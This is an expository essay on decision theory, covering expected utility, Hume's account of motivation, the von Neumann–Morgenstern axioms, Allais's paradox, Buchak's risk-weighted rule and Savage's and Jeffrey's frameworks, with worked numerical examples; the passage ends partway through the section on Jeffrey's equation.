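# Decision theory as the part of a mind that turns beliefs and values into action

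## What does a decision theory describe in a mind?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices depend, or ought to depend, on what the agent believes and values. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and psychologists work on it. The agent is usually a person. But in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) counts as an agent anything that can represent, evaluate and change the world around it, including juries and legislatures.

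Decision theory grew out of gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, and Pascal proposed giving each player the average winnings he could expect from playing on. As Lara Buchak recounts in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction it brings. In the twentieth century Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage let both the probabilities and the values be the agent's own.

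The modern theory has three ingredients: a picture of the world, a valuation of the ways things could turn out, and a set of options. A decision rule is a procedure that takes all three and returns a choice. Bradley opens with the example of someone who has an appointment she does not want to miss. If she walks, she will arrive a little late. If she takes the bus, she will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic, and she pays for a ticket either way. She thinks heavy and light traffic are equally likely and rates the four outcomes as follows.

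| | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Light traffic (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | very late, ticket paid: −2 | early, ticket paid: 1 |
| Walk | a little late: −1 | a little late: −1 |

The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and walking has −1, so she should take the bus. If her values stay the same but she thinks heavy traffic is more than two-thirds likely, she should walk. A change in her values can also reverse the answer. If she would lose a job by arriving very late, and rates that outcome at −10, she should walk even if heavy traffic is only 50% likely.

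### The basic terms

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, with every relevant fact settled, such as the traffic and the weather. People don't think through whole worlds when they make everyday decisions, but theorists use them because they give a tidy account of what a belief is about. A *proposition* is a claim that is true or false, and theorists identify it with the set of worlds in which it is true. "The traffic is heavy" is the set of all worlds with heavy traffic, however else they differ. "The traffic is heavy and it is raining" is the overlap between that set and the set of rainy worlds. Mathematicians call such sets *events*. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) uses a single set of worlds and attaches both beliefs and desires to subsets of it.

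A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, measured as a probability. It ranges from 0, when the agent is certain the proposition is false, to 1, when the agent is certain it is true. Credences in a set of alternatives must add up to 1 if exactly one of them has to be true, so a traveller who is 80 per cent confident of heavy traffic cannot be more than 20 per cent confident of light traffic.

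A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome or a world is by the agent's own standards. Real people care about others too, so *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text, does not equate utility with the agent's own wealth or welfare. Many readers do, because economists often assume that rational agents look only after themselves. The same text explains why the theory needs numbers, using the example of a mushroom that is probably a delicious paddy straw but may be a death cap. If the finder labels outcomes only "good" or "bad", eating looks like the better option, because it might end well while going hungry is certain to be bad. The labels leave out how much worse it is to die than to go hungry. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so adding ten to every entry in the bus table, or doubling them all, still leaves the bus as the best option.

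A *preference* is a comparative attitude in which an agent ranks one option above, below or equal to another. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition equate preference with choice, or with a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead consider it a judgement that explains the choice.

Probabilities are widely taken to represent beliefs, but Buchak describes a split over whether utilities correspond to anything in the head. Formalists hold that a utility function is a convenient summary of preferences and refers to nothing real. Psychological realists hold that it refers to something like strength of desire. A realist would say the −2 in the bus table measures how much the traveller minds being very late, while a formalist would treat it only as part of a summary of the traveller's preferences.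 One has to be a realist of some sort to ask where in a mind a goal is, as opposed to a belief.

### Hume's view and "direction of fit"

The idea that beliefs and desires play different roles in action is older than most of the mathematics of decision theory. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reasoning, he held, either traces relations among ideas, as arithmetic does, or discovers what causes what, and neither moves anyone by itself. A merchant totals his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it towards whatever will bring the pleasure or avert the pain. If we are indifferent to both a cause and its effect, we cannot care how they are connected.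 A traveller who did not care when she arrived could learn everything about the traffic and still have no motive to board the bus.

Hume inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason has none of its own. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his account, a passion is not a copy of anything, so it cannot be false as a belief can. He allowed that we may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgement. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it when someone convinces him that he is mistaken. Where no false judgement is involved, Hume held that even preferring the destruction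 of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

Later philosophers described the contrast as a difference in *direction of fit*, meaning that beliefs should change to match the world, whereas to desire something is to aim to change the world. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) retells the usual illustration, from Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases differ from the list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. *Direction of Fit* (International Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2013) reports that some philosophers have hoped to ground Hume's claim in this difference, so that no belief, not even one about what it is right to do, could motivate an action by itself.

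The metaphor of direction of fit has proved hard to define. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that, roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the believer has a perception to the contrary, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. Sobel and Copp reply with counterexamples. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Fred watches black clouds approach and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will not rain. Sue supports a football team only while it wins, so her desire for its success fades when it starts to lose. Smith's test seems to imply that Fred does not believe it will stay dry and that Sue does not want her team to succeed. Smith could reply that only a perception the person accepts as accurate drives out a belief,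 but accepting a perception as accurate already involves believing something, so the definition would be circular. Sobel and Copp find much the same problem in accounts based on how beliefs and desires *ought* to behave. Frost (2012), in a dissertation that builds on Anscombe's example, calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea".

These are objections to using direction of fit to explain what beliefs and desires are. They are weaker objections to the simpler observation that we hold beliefs and desires to different standards, which Sobel and Copp themselves accept. Hume's conclusion about motivation faces separate objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes philosophers who think that judging something good or obligatory can lead a person to act without any prior desire, and others who think desires are themselves beliefs about what is good.

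Decision theorists can proceed without resolving this dispute. Bradley regards Hume's claim about motivation as largely a question for empirical psychology, which a theory of rationality cannot settle. The expected-utility rule uses one set of numbers for how likely things are and another for how good they are. The traveller could still fill in the table with these numbers if her judgement that punctuality is good moved her directly, without a separate desire.

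Using one set of numbers for beliefs and another for wants also doesn't imply that beliefs never affect wants. The traveller will no longer want to catch the bus after hearing of a traffic jam. The economist Ken Binmore therefore limits the claim that preferences are independent of beliefs to *intrinsic* preferences, which nothing a person could learn would change. Bradley doubts that people generally have any. He observes that we want wealth, good looks and health in most circumstances, but not where they would make others envious enough to try to kill us.

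### Three uses of one formula

Decision theory describes something slightly different in each of its uses. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reviewed by Buchak (2009), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three roles for the theory: guiding action, assessing whether a choice was rational, and explaining or predicting behaviour.

The bus table can illustrate all of these uses. The traveller uses it for guidance when she enters her own credences and utilities at her front door, compares −0.5 with −1, and sets off for the bus stop. Suppose the traffic is heavy, she arrives very late, and a colleague wonders whether she chose badly. The colleague enters the numbers the traveller had that morning, gets the same result, and concludes that the choice was rational and the outcome was bad luck. If she had walked, with those same numbers, the colleague would have found fault with the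 choice even though it would have got her there sooner. Assessment in Bermúdez's sense also covers how she set up the problem, for instance whether she overlooked a taxi. If a neighbour sees her board the bus, knows her utilities, and assumes that she maximises expected utility, he can infer that she thought heavy traffic no more than two-thirds likely, which helps explain her choice. If he later learns that she has heard of roadworks that make a jam almost certain, he can predict that she will walk.

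Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can fill all these roles, because the formula leaves open questions that theorists must answer differently for each role. One such question is when two descriptions refer to the same outcome. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined a disease that threatened 600 lives. They tended to prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the experimenters described the same two options in terms of deaths, people tended to prefer the gamble to the certain loss of 400. A theorist assessing these choices will want to treat "200 saved" and "400 lost" as one outcome and call the pattern inconsistent, but has to treat them as different outcomes when explaining the choices, because the wording affected what people chose.

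Bermúdez also argues that the roles depend on one another, so a theory that cannot fill all of them cannot properly fill any. Buchak finds his first claim mostly convincing and this one much less so. She points out that assessors judge some things the agent could not have deliberated about, including how the agent framed the problem, so a theory might work for assessment but not help guide action. That seems right, so failure in one role is weak evidence of failure in the others.

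In her handbook chapter, Buchak divides the uses of decision theory differently. She treats guidance and assessment as two parts of one normative use. In the descriptive use, psychologists and economists predict behaviour, and they have largely given up expected utility as an account of real people. In the interpretive use, philosophers try to work out a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences. Buchak says the interpreter should assume only that people come close to maximising expected utility, since someone who dislikes getting wet may still once leave her umbrella at home when she is almost sure of rain.

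### What the theory leaves open

As a standard of rationality, decision theory tests only whether a choice fits the agent's beliefs and values, so a person can pass with bad beliefs and bad values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a minimal account of rationality", which sets aside what it is appropriate to desire and reasonable to believe. Bradley gives the example of someone who mistakes vinegar for wine and drinks it. Her choice may have maximised expected utility, but her belief was false, and whether she should have known better depends on her evidence.

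Values are more contentious. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose a pain on Tuesday over one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational because the man has no reason for the preference. Bradley replies that the man may be mistaken but is irrational only if he himself accepts that pain on a Tuesday counts as much as pain on any other day.

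John Broome doubts that a standard this undemanding can rule anything out. Buchak retells his example of Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he does not want to be a coward. His preferences appear to be circular. Maurice can answer that staying at home when he could have gone climbing is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, in which case his preferences are not circular. If every agent may draw such fine distinctions, nobody is ever inconsistent. Broome concludes that rationality itself must limit which differences can justify a preference. Bradley agrees that some limit is necessary but thinks it can come from the agent's other commitments, such as a commitment to treat people impartially.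 On that view, a theorist can show that someone is inconsistent only by appealing to something the person already values.

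## How do beliefs and values together produce a choice?

The expected-utility rule is easiest to follow as a procedure. The agent lists her options, and then the states of the world that affect how they turn out but lie outside her control. The states must cover every possibility without overlapping. For each pairing of an option with a state, she writes down the outcome and a utility for it, as in the bus table, and then picks the option with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the expected utility of an option A is

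EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(O₁) + P(S₂) × u(O₂) + …

where O₁ is the outcome that A would have in state S₁, and so on.

Suppose a hiker without a map comes to a fork in the road. She knows she is in one of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and generous city and the right path leads to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path leads to a pleasant village.

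| | Left World | Right World |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | golden city: 1 | swamp: −0.5 |
| Go right | badlands: −1 | village: 0.5 |

The hiker's choice at this fork neither changes which world she is in nor gives a clue to it. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when a choice does either. If she thinks the two worlds are equally likely, going left scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 and going right scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so she should go left.

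She can be much less confident of Left World and still go left. If p is her probability for Left World, left scores 1.5p − 0.5 and right scores 0.5 − 1.5p, and the two are equal when p is 1/3. The threshold is below one half because the wrong path leaves her 2 units worse off in Left World but only 1 unit worse off in Right World. She should therefore go right only if she thinks Right World is more than twice as likely as Left World.

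As with the bus, a change in either her beliefs or her values can reverse the choice. Suppose she meets a shepherd who says he has just sold cheese in a village down the right path, and her probability for Left World falls to 0.2. Left now scores −0.2 and right scores 0.2. Or suppose she meets no shepherd and the odds stay even, but she has grown tired of cities and now rates the village at 2. Right then scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, which beats left's 0.25.

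The description "golden city" leaves out much that she might care about, such as whether she can afford to stay there. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce for whether a description leaves out too much. If the agent would prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it, the description should mention that circumstance. Tables that passed this test would be enormous, so Joyce allows people to use a small table if they have good reason to believe that the full one would give the same answer.

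### Why a ranking is not enough

The hiker ranks the city first, then the village, the swamp and the badlands. Going left leads to the city or the swamp, and going right leads to the village or the badlands. If the two outcomes in each direction are equally likely, her ranking is enough for her to choose left, because she prefers the city to the village and the swamp to the badlands.

At other odds, the choice also depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. If her probability for Left World is 0.4, left scores 0.1 and right scores −0.1, so she should go left. Raising the village's value to 0.9 and lowering the swamp's to −0.9 leaves the ranking unchanged, but left now scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.9) = −0.14 and right scores 0.14, so she should go right. The ranking alone therefore cannot determine which path she should take.

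Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the distances with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with holiday destinations, but it works equally well for the hiker at the fork. Suppose she can choose between the village for certain and a lottery that sends her to the golden city if she wins and to the badlands if she loses. She will take the village if her chance of winning is tiny and the lottery if it is nearly 100 per cent, and at some chance in between she will not mind which she gets. If that chance is 3/4, the village lies three-quarters of the way up from the badlands to the city, so its utility is 0.5 on a scale from −1 for the badlands to 1 for the city. If that chance is 95 per cent, the village's utility is 0.9.

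As in the bus table, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If we put the badlands at 0 and the city at 1, the swamp is at 0.25 and the village at 0.75, and at even odds going left scores 0.625 and going right scores 0.375. Any scale that fits her answers can be converted into any other that fits them by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

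So it is meaningless to say that the city is twice as good as the village, because that is true on one of these scales and false on the other. But on every scale, the gap between the swamp and the village is twice the gap between the village and the city. We also can't use the numbers to compare people. Two hikers could give the same answers about every lottery even if one thinks the golden city is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad option.

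### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The lottery method assumes that the hiker values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this follows from four conditions, or *axioms*, on her preferences between lotteries.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many philosophers doubt that rationality demands this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

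*Transitivity* requires that someone who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A. The usual defence is that people who violate transitivity can lose money for nothing. Maurice, a character in an example by John Broome, would lose money this way if his preferences really were circular. He would swap a ticket to the mountains for a ticket to Rome, give up Rome to stay at home, and then pay to get his mountain ticket back. He would end up where he began, but with less money.

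Under *continuity*, if she ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B. This can sound wrong when A is terrible. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death to gain $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though there is a very small chance that a car will kill them.

*Independence* means that her ranking of A and B stays the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. For example, if she prefers the village to the swamp, she also prefers a coin flip between the village and the badlands to one between the swamp and the badlands.

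Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson lists a fifth axiom that other presentations leave implicit. Under this axiom, only the overall probability of each outcome matters, not the number of stages in the lottery.

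The fork shows roughly why the theorem holds. If the odds are even, going left leads to either the city or the swamp. The hiker is indifferent between the swamp and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of the city and a 3/4 chance of the badlands. By independence, she can replace the swamp with that lottery without changing the option's value. Going left is then equivalent to a 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8 chance of the city, with the badlands otherwise. The same substitution for the village turns going right into a 3/8 chance of the city. These chances, 0.625 and 0.375, are the expected utilities on the scale from 0 to 1. Once every option is a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, the hiker only has to prefer the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

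The theorem covers cases in which the agent knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table, or is willing to act as if she did. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar result in which the probabilities are also derived from her preferences. Neither result implies that she calculates expected utilities. An agent who satisfies the axioms behaves *as if* she were maximising expected utility. Formalists about utility want no more than this, but Stefánsson notes that many philosophers of economics do. To say that the hiker went left because left had the highest expected utility, we have to treat her utilities as more than a summary of her choices.

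### Caution as a matter of value

Most people would rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100, although the two are worth the same on average. The expected-utility rule can allow for this preference if the first $50 adds more utility than the second, because the coin flip then has a lower expected utility than the sure $50. Economists call this decline in added utility diminishing marginal utility, and on the standard theory, risk aversion consists entirely of it.

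Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, doubts that people avoid risk only because money matters less to them the more of it they have. She imagines two people who each choose a sure $50 over a gamble that pays either $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he prefers to be certain of getting something. The standard theory has to explain both choices by saying that extra money matters less to them, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

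The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the curve fits people's choices badly, which is a problem even for a formalist, who asks only that it fit them. Suppose someone turns down a coin flip between losing $10 and gaining $11 because of diminishing marginal utility. She must value the eleventh dollar above her present wealth at no more than 10/11 of the tenth-to-last dollar she already has. If she would still turn down the bet when she was $21 richer, the value of a dollar drops by the same proportion again. Rabin calculated that if she kept refusing it as she got richer, the 880th extra dollar would be worth at most 1/2,000 as much to her as the last dollar she has now. His theorem also implies that a person who would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich she was, must refuse one between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious.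 Rabin suggested that people instead measure gains and losses from their current position and give losses more weight.

### Allais's paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published a more direct challenge in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one ticket at random from a hundred, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
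|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: the gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice: the sure thing | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice: 33 winning tickets | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice: 34 winning tickets | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the sure thing in the first choice and the 33 winning tickets in the second. They reason that an extra $100 is not worth the risk of leaving with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. In the second choice they will probably leave with nothing either way, so they may as well try for the larger prize.

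No utilities fit both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the sure thing to the gamble must have utilities for which

u($2,400) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400).

Subtracting 0.66 × u($2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500).

If she also prefers the 33 winning tickets to the 34, then

0.67 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400) + 0.66 × u($0),

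and subtracting 0.66 × u($0) from both sides leaves

0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality. The argument doesn't depend on how fast the value of extra money diminishes, so changing the shape of the utility curve cannot remove the contradiction.

These people violate the independence axiom. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes, so under independence they should make no difference. Without that column of the table, the two choices are identical.

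Savage himself made choices that his theory forbids. According to Stefánsson, Savage decided that he had made a mistake and corrected it by reasoning. Most economists still seem to share his view that expected utility is the right standard, even if it describes people poorly. Philosophers have been more willing to say that he made no mistake.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak argues that knowing how much someone values each end, and how likely each act is to achieve it, does not settle what that person should do. One act may guarantee something fairly good while another offers a small chance of something excellent. The agent still has to decide how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better, and Buchak thinks rational people can decide this differently.

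She writes the decision into the rule as a *risk function*, r. For an option with two possible outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The agent starts from the worst she can get and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability instead of by the probability itself. The function runs from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1 and never falls in between. With more than two outcomes, she climbs from the worst to the best and weights each step up by r of the probability of getting at least that far.

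If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less than they would under expected utility, unless they are close to certain. With this function Bob, who values every dollar equally, would value the coin flip between $0 and $100 at 0.5² × 100 = $25, so he would take the $50. An agent compares options only by their worst outcomes if r is 0 for everything short of certainty, and only by their best outcomes if r is 1 for any chance above zero.

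The hiker might also have a third option, camping at the fork, which is worth 0 to her in either world. At even odds, going left has an expected utility of 0.25, so an expected-utility maximiser goes left. A second hiker has the same probabilities and utilities, but her r(p) = p². She rates going left at −0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = −0.125 and going right at −1 + 0.25 × 1.5 = −0.625, so she camps.

The same risk function can produce the choices that Allais described. If $0, $2,400 and $2,500 have utilities of 0, 10 and 11, the gamble is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.33² × 1, or about 9.91, which is less than the 10 of the sure thing. The 33 winning tickets are worth 0.33² × 11, or about 1.20, which is more than the 0.34² × 10, or about 1.16, of the 34 winning tickets. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would also choose the 33 tickets, but would choose the gamble over the sure thing.

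The difference comes from ticket 1. In the first choice, that ticket raises the chance of at least $2,400 from 99 per cent to certainty, which adds 0.0199 to the squared probability. In the second choice, it raises the chance of winning something from 33 to 34 per cent, which adds only 0.0067. Under the standard rule, the ticket adds 0.01 both times. But r(p) = p² does not produce Allais's pattern for all utilities. Someone who used it and whose utility was proportional to money would take the sure thing in the first choice and the 34 tickets in the second.

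The risk function measures how an agent goes about getting what she wants when she cannot be sure of getting all of it. It does not measure pessimism, because the cautious hiker thinks the swamp no more likely than the other hiker does. Buchak also denies that it is a desire for less risk or a belief about how much risk one ought to tolerate. In terms of direction of fit, it neither describes how the world is nor sets out how the agent would like it to be.

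### Redescribing the outcomes

Broome and others have replied that Allais's choices never conflicted with expected utility. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 is a different experience from getting nothing in a lottery you would probably have lost anyway. By Joyce's test, the table should include this difference if the chooser cares about it. The entry under ticket 1 for the gamble then becomes "$0 and regret". The contradiction disappears because the two choices are no longer identical when we cover up the last column.

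If the chooser otherwise values money in proportion to its amount, she will prefer the sure thing only if "$0 and regret" is worse to her than losing $900. Some people may feel regret that strongly. But a person who knew she would feel no regret, and so had no feeling to add to the table, could still want the certainty, as Bob does.

The reply also brings back the problem Maurice posed, that no choices will break the rule if any difference between outcomes may count. Broome would limit which differences count, and Thoma describes his limits as "rational requirements of indifference" between outcomes that a table lists separately. With these limits, some choices could break the rule again, but the limits are judgements about what it is reasonable to care about, and the expected-utility formula does not supply them.

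Richard Pettigrew, in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), gives a version of the reply that does not depend on regret. He assigns utilities to an outcome together with the act that led to it. He argues that someone who chooses a safe option gets £50 as a result of playing safe, never just £50. He compares this with an example in the spirit of Bernard Williams, in which a person may reasonably think a death she causes is worse than the same death caused by someone else.

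Pettigrew then divides each outcome's weight in Buchak's rule by the outcome's probability, and multiplies the result by the outcome's utility. For the cautious hiker at even odds, reaching the city by going left is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and ending up in the swamp by going left is worth 1.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75. Their ordinary average is −0.125, the same value that Buchak's rule gives. The same calculation works for any option, so everyone who follows Buchak's rule also maximises expected utility in Pettigrew's sense.

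Buchak warned that tying outcomes to acts would leave the utilities too unconstrained. Each outcome would belong to only one act, so a theorist could assume any probabilities and then pick utilities to match a person's choices. Observing the person choose between two acts would give no evidence about what they would do about a third. Pettigrew avoids this by calculating all the new utilities from the old ones in a fixed way. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that he has met this objection and raises another.

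Buchak's new objection is that Pettigrew's utilities do not keep the outcomes in a stable order. We can show this at the fork by adding ten to each of the hiker's original utilities, which ought to change nothing. The city is now worth 11 and the swamp 9.5. On Pettigrew's calculation, reaching the city by going left is then worth 5.5 and ending up in the swamp by going left is worth 14.25, so the swamp ranks above the city, whereas before the change it ranked below. If the hiker does prefer one to the other, these numbers cannot be measuring that preference. Buchak calls Pettigrew's utility "a muddle" of an attitude towards outcomes and an attitude towards risk.

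The redescription also makes it harder to tell an agent's values from her beliefs, because Pettigrew's weights depend on probabilities. If the hiker's probability for Left World rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of reaching the city by going left also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, though she likes the city no more than before. We can keep the rule fixed for everyone, but only by letting her beliefs affect what we call her values. We also still need the risk function to calculate the new utilities.

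### Could there be only one rational rule?

Defenders of expected utility can accept that people use different decision rules and still hold that only one is rational. An old argument for their view is that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run. This argument has become less popular, and it gives a hiker who will reach this fork only once little reason to follow the rule.

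Pettigrew, in a newer argument, treats the value that an agent puts on an act as an estimate of how well the act will turn out. Buchak illustrates the argument with two people who can bet on either side of a fair coin. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 units of utility and the other 0. Eulalie maximises expected utility and values each bet at 50. Rhoda uses r(p) = p² and values each at 25. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for Eulalie and 6,250 for Rhoda, so Eulalie's estimates are certain to be closer to the truth.

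Buchak points out that this shows only that Rhoda's estimates are worse as a set, not that she chose an act that is sure to turn out worse than another she could have chosen. The result also depends on how we measure error. Squaring penalises one big miss more than two medium ones, and if we added up the misses instead, both women would be out by 100.

Even if an argument of this kind succeeds and shows that rational agents share a rule, that rule can't be read off the hiker's table, which holds the same numbers whether she goes left or camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three components of expected utility theory: a utility function, a probability function, and a norm for combining them. Convincing the cautious hiker that she ought to maximise expected utility would give her a new belief about rationality, but she would keep camping until she started choosing that way.

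## What are values attached to: outcomes, propositions or whole worlds?

In the hiker's table, the columns have probabilities and the cells have utilities. She has beliefs about whether she is in Left World, and she values things like the golden city. Savage built this division into his theory. He called the columns *states* and the cells *outcomes*, and he defined an *act* as a function that assigns one outcome to each state. Going left, for example, assigns the city to Left World and the swamp to Right World.

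Richard Jeffrey dropped the division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, the agent assigns both a credence and a value to every proposition she takes seriously, including propositions about what she will do. Belief and desire are therefore different attitudes to the same objects, whereas in Savage's theory they have different objects.

### Savage's invented acts

Savage derived an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences between acts, and he counted every function from states to outcomes as an act. *Great Expectations. Part I* calls this a rather strong assumption that Savage needs for his theorem. The hiker has only two paths, but two states and four outcomes allow 4 × 4 = 16 functions. One of them leads to the village in Left World and to the golden city in Right World, which neither path does. Daniel Herrmann notes in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023)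 that ten states and ten outcomes give ten billion acts. The agent must rank all of them, a requirement John Broome calls the *Rectangular Field Assumption*.

Savage needs some of these invented acts to measure values and beliefs. A *constant act* has the same outcome in every state. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that the ranking of constant acts gives the ranking of outcomes. If the hiker prefers "the village in either world" to "the swamp in either world", she prefers the village to the swamp. Savage measures her beliefs using acts that have one outcome if an event happens and another if it does not. If she would rather bet on Left World than on Right World for the same prize, she thinks Left World is more likely.

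### Lemonade in hot weather

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a choice of drinks to show that Savage's requirements are hard to satisfy together. A shopper buying a drink for the weekend prefers lemonade if the weather is hot and cocoa if it is cold. One of Savage's axioms, *State Neutrality*, requires her to rank outcomes the same way whichever state is actual. If the outcomes are just "lemonade" and "cocoa", she violates it, although her tastes are not irrational. The theorist has to include the weather in the outcomes, which become lemonade in hot weather, lemonade in cold weather, cocoa in hot weather and cocoa in cold weather. She can then rank these four the same way in either state.

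But the weather is also the state. Two states and four outcomes again allow 16 acts, and 12 of them are contradictory. For example, one gives her lemonade in hot weather on a cold weekend. Adding detail makes this worse. If it also matters to her whether the friend who will share the drink loves lemonade or cocoa, there are four states and eight outcomes. These allow 4,096 acts, of which only 16 make sense.

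The constant acts, which were supposed to reveal how she ranks the outcomes, are now all contradictory too, because nobody can have lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. James Dreier has argued that the problem is not so important, but it is hard to see how the shopper could form a preference between two things she knows to be impossible.

The same problem arises when we try to reconcile Allais's choices with expected utility by including regret in the descriptions of outcomes. Suppose one outcome is "$0 after a gamble that was almost sure to win". Savage's agent must then rank an act that has this outcome on every ticket, even though a gamble that loses on every ticket could not have been almost sure to win.

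Savage's theory also requires states whose probability does not depend on the agent's choice. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, the natural states are the different lengths of time she might live, but smoking makes the shorter ones more likely. A theorist could instead use the different ways her body might be disposed to react to smoke. But to choose suitable states, the theorist must already know which facts the smoker believes are independent of her choice, and Savage hoped to infer her beliefs from her preferences.

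### Jeffrey's equation

Jeffrey avoids these problems by letting the agent describe her situation as she sees it. The value of a proposition, which he calls its *desirability*, is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. In symbols,

V(p) = V(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + V(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on form a *partition* of p, which means that exactly one of them is true if p is. P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p.

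Suppose the shopper thinks hot weather is 70 per cent likely, has no idea yet which drink she will buy, and does not think her purchase is a clue to the weather. Her probabilities and values might be as follows.

| | Hot weekend | Cold weekend |
|---|---|---|
| She buys lemonade | probability 0.35, value 8 | probability 0.15, value −2 |
| She buys cocoa | probability 0.35, value 1 | probability 0.15, value 6 |

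Given that she buys lemonade, the weather is hot with probability 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. The desirability of buying lemonade is therefore 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5. For cocoa it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, so she should buy lemonade. Savage's rule would give the same answer. The two rules can differ in other cases, because Jeffrey's probabilities are conditional on the act. The smoker can ask how long she is likely to live given that she smokes. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is the right kind of probability for choosing an act.

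The same equation applies to things the shopper cannot choose. If the weekend is hot, she is equally likely to have bought either drink, so the desirability of hot weather is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. For cold weather it is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 6 = 2.

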